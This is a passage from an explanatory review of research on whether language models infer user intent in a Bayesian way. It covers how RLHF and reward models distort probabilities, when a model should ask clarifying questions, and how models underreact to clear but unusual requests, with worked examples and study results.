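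Falck and colleagues tested models from Llama 2 and Mistral to GPT-4. Given 50 coin tosses, most models passed when they continued the sequence for 25 tosses, with GPT-4 as the main exception, but failures were more common when they continued it for 100. When the observations were numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a task in which sentences described patients' symptoms and diagnoses. In the coin experiment, the largest GPT-3 model did better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may be responsible. That would be a problem for the Bayesian account of instruction tuning, although the models also differ in many other ways.

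Failure over a long continuation is weak evidence of failure in a single reply, because small errors accumulate. Falck and colleagues point out that a model with a small chance of going astray at each step is likely to do so eventually. If the chance is 1% per step, the chance of going astray at least once is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian, since reordering the same examples changes their predictions. They measure how much this deviation raises log loss above that of exact Bayesian inference. For Qwen 2.5 models that had seen 256 coin tosses, the increase was 0.011 to 0.020 bits per prediction, compared with the 1 bit of uncertainty in a fair coin toss. This is small, but after 256 tosses almost any sensible method gives nearly the same answer.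 In a harder task with less evidence, continuing a noisy linear relationship, the increase for the seven-billion-parameter model was 0.39 bits after 25 examples and 0.13 after 100. A single user instruction is much closer to the case with little evidence.

Chlon and colleagues provide stronger support for a Bayesian description by comparing language models with a predictor that copies past frequencies and so gives zero probability to anything it has not yet seen. The language models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to this predictor's, and the difference was largest when there were few observations.

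In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the prompt with five independently sampled answers removed most of the drift, and so did fine-tuning with a penalty for inconsistency. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that stable averages are necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. A user also normally gets only the first answer, before the probabilities have settled.

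### Recent models

All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested some newer models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, on classifying invented proteins. The prompt gave the prior probability of each of eight classes, the exact probabilities behind every measurement and the results so far. The model had to state the posterior.

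When the models answered without first reasoning, their posteriors moved far from the correct ones after a few measurements. With reasoning, the newer models came close to the exact answer and made mostly arithmetic errors. On a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly with reasoning alone but matched the Bayesian standard when it could write and run code.

The answers without reasoning are more relevant to the theory of amortized inference, because a model that has amortized the calculation shouldn't need to write it out. The results with reasoning show that recent models can apply Bayes' rule explicitly when the prompt supplies the prior and the likelihoods, but real users don't supply either.

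*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared each model's posterior with the one implied by its own stated prior and likelihoods, which avoided the need for an external standard. The two posteriors did not consistently match. There is less evidence about recent models and users' preferences. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether models keep track of preferences over long histories. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%, where guessing would give 20%.

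In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked the more basic question of whether a model's answers fit any single belief. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. Each case had one unknown fact, such as whether the patient had the disease. For every case, they asked each model 16 questions in separate prompts, some calling for a probability and others for a decision.

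They then used some of the answers to estimate one number per case, the model's degree of belief, and used that number to predict the other answers. Their method assumes that a higher belief always makes a positive decision more likely. The triviality objection does not apply, because one number restricted in this way cannot reproduce arbitrary behaviour.

For the most capable models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, the estimated belief ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models scored much lower and were more sensitive to wording. A model should make the same decision whether it is told to act above a probability of 33%, told that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins two points or loses one. Weaker models often set a higher threshold for the bet, while the strongest models showed little difference.

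Filbry and colleagues found less consistency across separate conversations. When they asked about related events in different conversations, the models' probabilities broke basic rules in more than half of the 30 scenarios for nearly every model and rule. For example, a model might give a narrower event a higher probability than a broader one that includes it. Within a single conversation, the newer models were mostly consistent. The two studies tested different models and set different standards. Smolin and Wilder allow for noise around a shared belief, whereas Filbry and colleagues count any violation.

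A model can be consistent and still be wrong. If a model always acted as if 95% of people who write "clean up this paragraph" wanted errors fixed, its behavior would fit a single belief perfectly, but the correct figure in the running example is 73%. Smolin and Wilder's cases also concern facts about the world, not what a user wants.

Their results for reasoning may still matter for intent. They sampled five separate chains of reasoning about the same case from each of two models, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek V3.2, and asked for a probability several times after each chain. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the chains. If reasoning about intent varies as much, a model could interpret the same instruction differently from one run to the next and respond differently as a result.

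## From several possible intents to one response

A model that has inferred a posterior over intents still has to write one reply. For "clean up this paragraph", the probabilities are 0.73 for fixing errors, 0.22 for a new style and 0.05 for a shorter text. The model could pick an intent at random in those proportions, or always act on the most likely one. It could also choose the response with the highest expected value, which may mean offering several versions or asking the user. Training on log loss pushes a model towards picking at random in those proportions, while training on reward pushes it away from doing so. The premise that training rewards accurate probabilities therefore holds for only part of these models' training.

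### Guess, cover or ask

Suppose the user's loss is 1 for a wrong reading of the request, 0.1 for a question that settles what the user meant, and 0.06 for each extra version the user has to read past in a reply.

| What the model does | Chance of missing the user's intent | Other cost | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples an intent from the posterior | 41% | 0 | 0.41 |
| Serves the likeliest intent | 27% | 0 | 0.27 |
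| Gives a corrected and a restyled version | 5% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Asks | 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Sampling does worst because it succeeds only when the model happens to draw what the user wants. Yet training with log loss produces roughly this policy. The posterior predictive correctly forecasts what a user will want, but sampling from it is a poor way to choose a response. About as many users get a restyled paragraph as want one, but most of those who get one wanted something else.

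The model should ask whenever the probability that its best guess is wrong, multiplied by the loss from a mistake, exceeds the loss from asking. Here that product is 0.27, which decision theorists call the expected regret, or the value of perfect information. If the loss from asking is 0.1, the model should ask whenever the most likely intent has a probability below 0.90. A model that had learned the responders' figure of 0.95 for error-fixing would estimate its risk at only 0.05 and answer without asking, and 27% of users would get the wrong thing. Accurate probabilities would not change the best guess in this example, but the model needs them to decide whether to ask.

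The result is sensitive to the assumed losses. A clumsier question, such as "Shall I change the style?", doesn't help users who want a shorter text, and this raises the expected loss from asking to 0.15. If a user can correct a misreading in a few words, so that the loss from it is only 0.3, guessing has an expected loss of 0.08 and is better than asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) builds this case into its assistant.

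People seem to make a similar trade-off. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 participants scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. The bartender could name the kind the customer probably wanted, list everything, or ask. When the customer's taste was uncertain, participants tended to list everything if the menu was short and to ask if it was long. A second experiment used requests, such as fetching a pot from a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to take various actions. They rated asking about 20 points higher when there was some uncertainty than when there was none, but more uncertainty raised the rating no further. When a mistake would be serious, such as taking a sledgehammer to the wrong door, the rating for asking rose by only about 4 points.

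A simple threshold would produce this jump followed by a plateau. A random choice fails half the time with two cabinets and two-thirds of the time with three, and either risk may already be high enough to justify a short question. The small effect of cost is harder to reconcile with the calculation, although participants were rating imagined situations and did not have to pay for a broken door.

### What a reward does to the probabilities

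A model trained only to maximize reward should end up always giving its highest-scoring response. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse and points out that neither better exploration nor a more accurate reward prevents it.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Let q₀ be that model, q the one in training and r(x, y) the reward for response y to instruction x. Training then maximizes

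J(q) = average reward under q − β · KL(q ‖ q₀),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible q is

q*(y | x) = q₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the exponentiated reward in the place of the likelihood. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out in full, rewrites the objective as J(q) = β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ q*). The first term does not depend on q, and the second is at its best when q equals q*. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the penalty is no mere patch, and that reinforcement learning of this kind approximates a posterior.

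The optimum is a posterior over responses, though, and the "evidence" has nothing to do with the particular user. Suppose an instruction-tuned model gives a light correction its correct probability of 0.70 and everything else, again treated as one alternative, 0.30. Suppose also that the reward for each is the share of users it suits, so 0.70 and 0.30. The optimum then gives a light correction a probability of 0.78 with β = 1 and 0.99 with β = 0.1. The popularity of error-fixing has counted twice, once in the prior and again in the reward. A posterior over intents would not have changed, because no user has supplied new information about what they want.

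A reward that only screened out bad work would keep corrections and rewrites in the ratio of 70 to 30. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. If the target multiplies the prior by zero for responses with a curse and by one for all others, the acceptable responses keep their relative probabilities. Comparisons by raters instead produce a reward that ranks acceptable responses against one another, which distorts those probabilities.

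Real training may also miss the target q*. Log loss and this objective measure the mismatch in opposite directions. If the target probabilities are 0.70 and 0.30 and the model gives the second response zero probability, its log loss is infinite, but KL(q ‖ q*) is only 0.36 nats. Both measures have the same minimum if the network can reach it. If it cannot, dropping an alternative may add little to KL(q ‖ q*), and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small β then drives the model towards collapse. In experiments on reasoning, *ARMOR* (2026) found that a heavier penalty sharply reduced the divergence it acts on, while the divergence in the other direction, which rises when a model drops alternatives, shrank much more slowly. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches a milder conclusion in a theoretical analysis of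 planning tasks, where the variety of outputs keeps falling without the penalty, while the penalty preserves some variety but lowers training accuracy.

Collapse mostly does no harm to a user who sees only one reply. In the table, responding to the most likely intent gives a loss of 0.27, while sampling gives 0.41, so a model that always gives its best response serves users better than one that reproduces their diversity. Korbak and colleagues concede that for tasks like translation one may want only the best output, but they argue that a full distribution still lets us measure the model's uncertainty, and that methods that use the whole distribution often find better outputs than the most probable one.

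The first of these replies matters more for intent. Once the model makes a light correction with probability 0.99, its output no longer shows whether 99% of users want that or only 73% do, and the decision to ask the user depends on that difference. The model could still represent the difference internally, as Kwon's probes suggest for simpler cases, but the frequency of its responses would not show it.

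Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing β and takes the reward model as given. The reward model averages in its own way over people who want different things.

### Raters who want different things

A reward model usually learns from pairs of responses. It assigns each response a score u, and training adjusts the scores so that exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))) is close to the probability that a rater prefers response a to response b. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what happens when the rater's choice also depends on information missing from the reward model's input, which they call hidden context. The rater's identity is one example, and the intent behind an instruction also fits the definition.

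They proved that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the learned scores rank responses by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. A response's Borda count is its average probability of being preferred to the alternatives, regardless of how strong each preference is. In their example, an assistant for college applicants learns from students who mostly come from richer families and slightly prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The reward model therefore gives higher scores to answers that omit the grant, although the few students who need the information lose far more than the others gain.

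To apply the theorem to the running example, suppose the raters are the users and know what they wanted. Each response is worth 1 if it serves the user's intent and 0 if it does not, minus the penalty given earlier for any reading or answering it requires.

| Response | Value if errors (73%) | Value if style (22%) | Value if shorter (5%) | Expected value | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
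| Corrected version only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 76% |
| Corrected and restyled versions | 0.94 | 0.94 | −0.06 | 0.89 | 59% |
| Clarifying question | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 16% |

The reward model ranks the three responses in the reverse order of their expected value. The question loses to the plain correction by 73 votes to 27, because everyone who wanted errors fixed would rather have skipped the question, and each of their votes counts the same whether the voter lost 0.1 or 1. The question loses to the two-version reply by 95 votes to 5. A model that maximizes this reward will guess, no matter how well it has inferred the posterior.

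Raters such as InstructGPT's labellers see only the prompt, so a rater who is unsure what the user meant can value a clarifying question that the user would have found unnecessary. The arithmetic therefore applies best to feedback from users themselves, which is in other respects better evidence of intent.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the ranking does match expected value if hidden context varies the value of every response in the same way, as independent noise would. Ambiguous instructions are far from meeting this condition, because a guess is excellent for some users and useless for others, while a clarifying question is about equally good for all. They prove that no method that uses only which response won can always recover the ordering by expected value.

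They propose having the reward model output a distribution of scores for each response, with a wide spread indicating that raters would disagree about it. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which criterion applied. The visible text explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the hidden disagreement. They then scored each response by the low end of its distribution, which penalizes anything some raters would strongly dislike. In one version, this cut the share of jailbreak prompts for which the reward model scored the harmful reply higher from 25%, the figure for an ordinary reward model, to 13%. Scoring responses this way would also favour a clarifying question over a guess, although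 they did not test ambiguous requests.

### Distributions that a model can describe but not sample

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, directly tested how far trained models depart from the probabilities they should follow. They told a model to choose among options with stated probabilities, called it 200 times and compared the frequencies of its choices with the target. When the target probabilities for three options were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, chose them with frequencies of about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01.

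They measured error by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Over five such tasks, the average error was 0.52 when the model sampled and 0.03 when it described the distribution in a single reply. Raising the sampling temperature, a setting that flattens a model's probabilities, could not fix this. On some targets, the top option was so much more probable than the others that a 70/30 split would have needed a temperature of about 17, and the service allows at most 2.

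To see where the problem arises, Jang and colleagues tested OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training.

| OLMo-2 after | Average sampling error |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.236 |
| Instruction tuning | 0.321 |
| Preference training on chosen and rejected responses | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 0.442 |

Reward explains only part of the total rise in error, since about two-fifths of it came with instruction tuning, which uses log loss. A version of Mistral 7B also had a much larger error than its base model (0.45 against 0.20), though its developers describe only supervised fine-tuning. More training does not by itself explain the rise. Further pretraining of a Qwen2.5 model, mostly on code, slightly lowered its error from 0.20 to 0.17, whereas the instruction-tuned version reached 0.54.

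This is still consistent with the log-loss argument. If all responders answer the most likely reading, the data contain no spread for the model to match, and too many passes through the data would sharpen the probabilities further. Jang and colleagues did not separate these causes. Because each OLMo-2 stage builds on the one before, their figures show when the error grew but not what each stage would have done alone. The comparisons between base and tuned models also cover only models with seven or eight billion parameters.

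Choosing at random on request is an odd task, and a model could fail at it while inferring intent perfectly well. The error of 0.03 for descriptions is also less impressive than it looks, because the prompt had stated the distribution and the model mainly had to repeat it. A better test used 100 questions from American opinion surveys, where the model had to supply the proportions itself. When GPT-4o answered as one simulated respondent after another, its pooled answers had an error of 0.46, and for more than half of the respondent-question pairs tested it gave the same answer all 50 times. When it described the distribution of opinion directly, the error was 0.22. So the model's knowledge of how people differ was considerably better than its simulated answers indicated, but far from exact. Running a model repeatedly on "clean up this paragraph" and counting the replies is therefore a bad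 way to estimate its posterior over intents. Asking it to list what users might mean should work better.

### Training a model to list the readings

In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), Saparina and Lapata tested repeated sampling on requests with several valid interpretations. They sampled answers from Qwen3 4B, a small open model, without mentioning ambiguity. One dataset, Ambrosia, contains requests for database queries, such as "show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers. Ten samples found hardly more of the valid interpretations than a single sample did (24% against 21%), and they never covered all the interpretations of any ambiguous request in the test set. On a dataset of questions about short passages, using ten samples instead of one raised the share of ambiguous questions with every answer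 covered only from 11% to 19%.

Saparina and Lapata's result shows that ordinary sampling does not reliably reveal the alternatives. Their conclusion that the model's output distribution does not inherently capture the ambiguity is slightly too strong, because they used standard sampling settings, which discard improbable tokens. Even without that cut-off, ten samples would miss a reading that has a probability of 0.05 about 60% of the time.

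The IntentRL method has the model write up to five interpretations in one reply, each with its answer, so that the model can take the earlier interpretations into account when it writes each new one. For ambiguous requests, reinforcement learning rewards recall, the share of valid answers that the reply contains. For clear requests, it rewards precision, the share of the reply's answers that are correct, which discourages the model from inventing alternatives.

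On Ambrosia, IntentRL raised the share of ambiguous requests with every reading covered from 3.8% with prompting alone to 74.1%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data reached 58.8%, and GPT-5.4, with the same prompt and its highest reasoning effort, reached 16%. On a second database benchmark, not used in training, IntentRL covered every reading for 49% of requests and supervised fine-tuning for 9%. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to narrow a model to one reading, though it does when the reward goes to one best answer.

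The mix of training data mattered as much as the reward. Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous examples until they outnumbered the clear ones three to one. Without this step, coverage on Ambrosia was only 9.2%, because clear requests dominated the data and a single answer reliably earned a reward. Training on ordinary instruction data, from which labellers may have dropped the confusing prompts, probably also leads models to give a single answer.

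IntentRL does not produce a posterior, because recall gives equal credit for every valid reading. A model would get the same reward for finding the 5% who want a shorter text as for finding the 73% who want errors fixed. The method suits cases in which an extra answer does little harm. The trained model also lists too many answers. On the clear questions about passages, only 41% of its answers were correct, about the same as before training.

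### Why models seldom ask

A model may miss an ambiguity, or notice it and answer anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to distinguish these cases using 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When they asked ten models whether each question was ambiguous, most recognized 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked the questions directly, the models usually answered more than 95% of the time, and even the model that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions. The models asked for clarification even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

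Most of the models did worse at recognizing clear questions than ambiguous ones, so some of their apparent ability to spot ambiguity is just a tendency to call any question ambiguous. That tendency is too small to explain the whole gap between judging a question ambiguous and asking the user to clarify it. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards models more for answering than for admitting doubt, which fits the vote of 73 to 27, but they did not test this.

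They tested models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, which are now old. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Without special instructions, both models generally answered first and let the user correct them. The users were simulated, and each had a fixed set of preferences and revealed one only when the model asked about it or got it wrong.

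### The case for not asking

Telling a model to ask more questions does not reliably help. When Dutta and colleagues instructed GPT-5.4 to seek clarification of ambiguous factual questions, wrong assumptions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83, conversations more than doubled in length, and final accuracy fell from 63% to 60%. On requests for charts, the same instruction did much less harm, and accuracy barely changed. A prompt they refined using examples of both kinds of mistake did better, raising the share of factual conversations free of wrong assumptions and needless questions from 32% to 39%. The earlier calculation assumed that a question settles the matter at a penalty of 0.1, which holds only if the model is good enough at asking.

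Questions also take attention that the user may need elsewhere. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents working on several tasks for one person. In that setting, an agent that searches for a missing detail itself leaves the person free to help with another task. Everyone who writes an ambiguous phrase also has to answer the question, including the 73% for whom the guess would have been right.

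Users seem to mind clarifying questions less than this suggests. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or a flat. For half of them, the assistant first asked two multiple-choice questions about their preferences and then followed the answers. These participants were somewhat more satisfied than the others (5.3 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and felt better understood, and only 17% of them agreed that answering had taken extra effort.

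The drawback was that people who had answered questions became less critical of the recommendations that followed. They spent an average of 55 seconds reading each one, compared with 81 seconds for people who had not. Zheng and colleagues had planted a fault in two of every three recommendations, such as a smart lock that would arrive after the user's deadline. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for the other group, and they also accepted more of the sound ones. They accepted faulty recommendations more often when the fault concerned a topic the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it did not (43%), as if they assumed the assistant had already dealt with any topic it asked about.

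The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of a better-fitting answer, and none of the participants had to live in the flat they chose. Still, it suggests that asking carries a loss that the simple calculation leaves out. Suppose one reply in five contains a fault, and a fault that slips through has a loss of 1, the same as a misread request. The 13-point rise in acceptance then adds about 0.03 to the expected loss from asking, much less than the 0.17 that asking saves over guessing. If the loss from such a fault is ten times as large, the rise adds 0.26, and the model should guess.

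## Rare intents

A model that acts on the most likely intent consistently fails users who want something unusual. The model may have correctly assigned their intent a low probability, or it may have given too little weight to clear evidence for it, and the user sees the same failure either way.

Of the 410 users who wrote "clean up this paragraph", 20 wanted a shorter text. The exact posterior for shortening is 0.05, so a model that corrects the errors gives these 20 users the wrong edit even though its inference is correct. Shortening the paragraph for everyone would give the other 390 the wrong edit. More data about the same population would only confirm the 0.05. To identify the users who want a shorter text, the model has to ask or the users have to say more in their requests.

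Suppose a user adds "it has to fit on one slide", and someone who wants a shorter text is 200 times more likely to add these words than someone with either of the other intents. The odds that the user wanted a shorter text were 20 to 390. Multiplying by 200 makes them 4,000 to 390, which is a posterior probability of about 0.91.

A learned mapping might respond less strongly. For example, it might respond to only the square root of the ratio, about 14 instead of 200. This figure does not come from measurements of any language model.

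| Posterior probability | Fix errors | Rewrite the style | Shorten the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clean up this paragraph" alone | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| With the added words, exact | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| With the added words, square root | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.42 |

The model still gives error-fixing a slightly higher probability, so it corrects the errors. It does this even though 91% of the people who send this longer instruction want a shorter text, and we could not reasonably ask the user to do more.

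Underreaction does little harm when the intent is common. If the added words had been 200 times more likely under error-fixing, the exact posterior for error-fixing would be 0.998 and the square-root version would be 0.97. The harm grows as the intent gets rarer. With exact inference, an intent that starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 reaches a probability of one half when the words are 1,000 times more likely under that intent than under the alternatives. With the square root, the words must be a million times more likely.

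### Why training tolerates underreaction

Errors on rare instructions barely affect the average training loss, so a model with limited capacity trades accuracy on them for accuracy on common ones. Suppose that, among users who write "clean up this paragraph", 2% of those who want a shorter text mention the slide, compared with 0.01% of the others. Out of a million users, 439 then send the instruction that mentions the slide, and about 410,000 send the phrase with or without that mention.

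On those 439 requests, the square-root mapping has an excess log loss of at most 0.54 nats, which adds at most about 0.0002 nats to the average over all users. Reducing the loss on the bare phrase by a further 0.001 nats would lower that average by 0.0004 nats. If the network has capacity for only one of these improvements, training favours the tiny improvement on the common bare phrase over correcting the mapping on the 439 requests.

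The network's mistakes should also lean towards error-fixing, because the longer instruction contains a familiar phrase, and a network with few examples of the whole instruction will generalize from the part it has seen often. This affects users whose unusual request resembles a common one. It does not affect a rare intent expressed in familiar words. Few people may want a paragraph shortened, but "shorten this" is a common enough phrase that the network has probably learned it well.

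Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured how much accuracy a shared mapping loses. In a variational autoencoder, one network (the encoder) maps an image to an approximate posterior over hidden variables, and a second network reconstructs the image from those variables. The encoder can output only distributions from a fixed family, such as independent normal distributions. Let p be the true posterior for an image, q the encoder's output and q* the best member of the family for that particular image. The total error then splits into two parts:

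KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q* ‖ p) + [KL(q ‖ p) − KL(q* ‖ p)].

The first part is the approximation gap, which exists because the family is too simple. The part in brackets is the amortization gap, which exists because one encoder serves every image. In the running example, three probabilities can express the exact posterior, so the approximation gap is zero and the whole divergence between the last two rows of the table, 0.76 nats, is amortization gap.

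Cremer and colleagues found q* by optimizing the distribution separately for each of up to 1,000 images. With independent normal distributions, the amortization gap was 1.3 nats for handwritten digits, 4.2 for pictures of clothing and 37.5 for simplified colour photographs, the hardest data. Its share of the total error rose from about half for the digits to 72% for the photographs. These figures are averages over images, so they do not show whether unusual images fared worse than typical ones.

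### Urns and the cases a learner has met

The theory of Dasgupta and colleagues, that a limited recognition model is more accurate for common queries, makes the missing connection to frequency. Dasgupta (2019), in *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, sets out the model and its tests in detail. A small neural network receives the prior, the likelihoods and an observation, and outputs a probability for each hypothesis h. Its parameters φ minimize

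Σ P_query(d) · KL(Q_φ(h | d) ‖ P(h | d)), summed over queries d,

where Q_φ is the network's answer, P(h | d) is the exact posterior and P_query(d) is how often the query occurs.

The queries come from a classic task in psychology. One urn contains mostly red balls and another mostly blue ones. Someone picks an urn, draws some balls from it and asks which urn it was. To describe people's answers, psychologists use a version of Bayes' rule with two extra weights:

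posterior ∝ P(d | h)^α_L × P(h)^α_P.

In exact inference, both weights equal 1. A likelihood weight α_L below 1 means underreaction to the evidence. The square root in the running example corresponds to α_L = 0.5.

Dasgupta trained networks on the problems from 15 published experiments. Like people, a network with two hidden units underreacted to the draws, especially when they were most informative. It gave almost the same answer to every problem whose exact posterior was above about 0.993. A network with eight hidden units came very close to the exact answers, so limited capacity caused the underreaction.

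The mix of queries also affected the network's answers. In another simulation, where the draws in 90% of the training problems contained almost no information about the urn, the two-unit network kept nearly all its answers between about 0.27 and 0.73, however strong the evidence was. Of these simulations, this one is the closest to the slide example. If most of the words that users add to a request reveal little about their intent, a limited network can do well on average by discounting added words, but it will also discount the few that make the intent clear.

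Dasgupta also tested 201 people. Participants saw a wheel of fortune showing the prior probability of each urn, saw the urns' contents, and judged which urn a ball had come from. In the first 80 trials, one group had an informative wheel (probabilities of 0.7 to 0.9) and nearly uninformative urns (half or 60% of the balls in one colour), while the other group had a nearly uninformative wheel and informative urns. Both groups then did the same two kinds of test problem.

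People who had previously seen informative urns gave the ball a weight of 0.92 and the prior a weight of 0.78. For people who had seen uninformative urns, the weights were 0.70 and 0.88. Both groups solved the same test problems, so the difference must come from the urns they had seen before. The difference in the prior's weight is relevant to how a learner copes when base rates change.

The effect in people was much smaller than in the simulated networks, whose weights on the ball were 0.71 and 0.21. If we apply the human weights to the slide example and leave the prior at full strength, the posterior for shortening is 0.87 or 0.68, and either is high enough to shorten the text. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism but not a discount as severe as the square root. It also varied how informative the evidence had been rather than how rare a hypothesis was, so it only indirectly tests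 how the theory applies to rare intents.

### Clear but unusual requests to language models

Researchers can test a language model for underreaction by giving it an uncommon task in clear wording and checking whether its response still drifts towards a more common task.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues predicted from the training objective alone that a network trained to predict text should be more accurate when the right answer is probable text, even in tasks where probability should not matter. Decoding a simple cipher is one such task, because the coded message and the rule determine the answer. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words.

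Performance depends on how familiar the task is, as well as how familiar the answer is. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes earlier work by Prabhakar and colleagues on ciphers that shift each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B did well with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common in text online. They did less well with other shifts, even though a shift of 12, for example, is no harder in principle than one of 13.

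These results don't quite isolate underreaction, because the model may be extracting the evidence poorly rather than giving it too little weight. A model that decodes some letters wrongly has only weak evidence about the message, so it is reasonable for it to lean towards a probable sentence. Either way, a user who makes a clear but unusual request gets the answer to a common one.

Altered puzzles are closer to the slide example, since one changed detail should override a familiar pattern. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the trick no longer applied. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday simply because three days have passed.

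Nine models answered every item ten times, and 100 people answered six items each. The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word, to see which ones it had memorized.

| | Genuine riddles solved | Altered riddles solved | Riddles recalled almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
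| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Average of all nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 25% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

About nine in ten of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. The better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version, which is good evidence that the familiar pattern causes the errors. But a familiar pattern doesn't have to cause errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and solved most of the altered ones.

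The comparison with people is weaker evidence than it appears, because Fascendini and colleagues excluded the few answers from participants who already knew a riddle. The remaining answers came from people who had no memorized solution to resist.

They also consider the objection that the models are inferring rationally, since nearly every text of this form does contain a trick. They reply that the models still fail to check whether the content calls for one. The objection has some force when applied to a user's intent, because a person who sends a famous riddle with one word changed may have misremembered it and want the famous answer, so exact inference could also favour the trick. It has less force when the change makes the famous answer wrong, as when the lion behind the third door has gone three days without food instead of three years and is probably still alive.

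Another experiment makes it unlikely that the models can't solve the easier problems. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) simplified well-known puzzles and then moved them to a new setting, without the familiar wording. Every model did better in the new setting.

In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) used instructions rather than puzzles. They tested models on requests that contradict the habits models acquire in instruction tuning. To create these requests, they listed the conventions that annotators follow in common tuning datasets and reversed them, producing eight types. One type asks for ten pieces of advice without lists or separate paragraphs. Another asks the model to answer ten easy questions and get exactly five wrong. The benchmark has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, and language models grade the responses.

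On the English half, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 75.7 out of 100, and GPT-5 scored 73.7. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a large open model that answers without reasoning first, scored 40.3. It ranked fifth on IFEval, a benchmark of conventional instructions, but fifteenth on this one, so its skill at following ordinary instructions did not carry over to unusual ones.

Zhang and colleagues blame the failures on overfitting to annotators' conventions, but they did not measure how often each kind of request occurs in training data. In some of the failures, the model probably inferred the intent correctly. GPT-4.1 scored 83 when asked for code without comments and only 31 when asked for deliberate mistakes, though it is unlikely to have misunderstood the second request. Preference training that rewards correct answers could make a model less likely to give wrong ones on request, and producing exactly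 five errors also requires counting.

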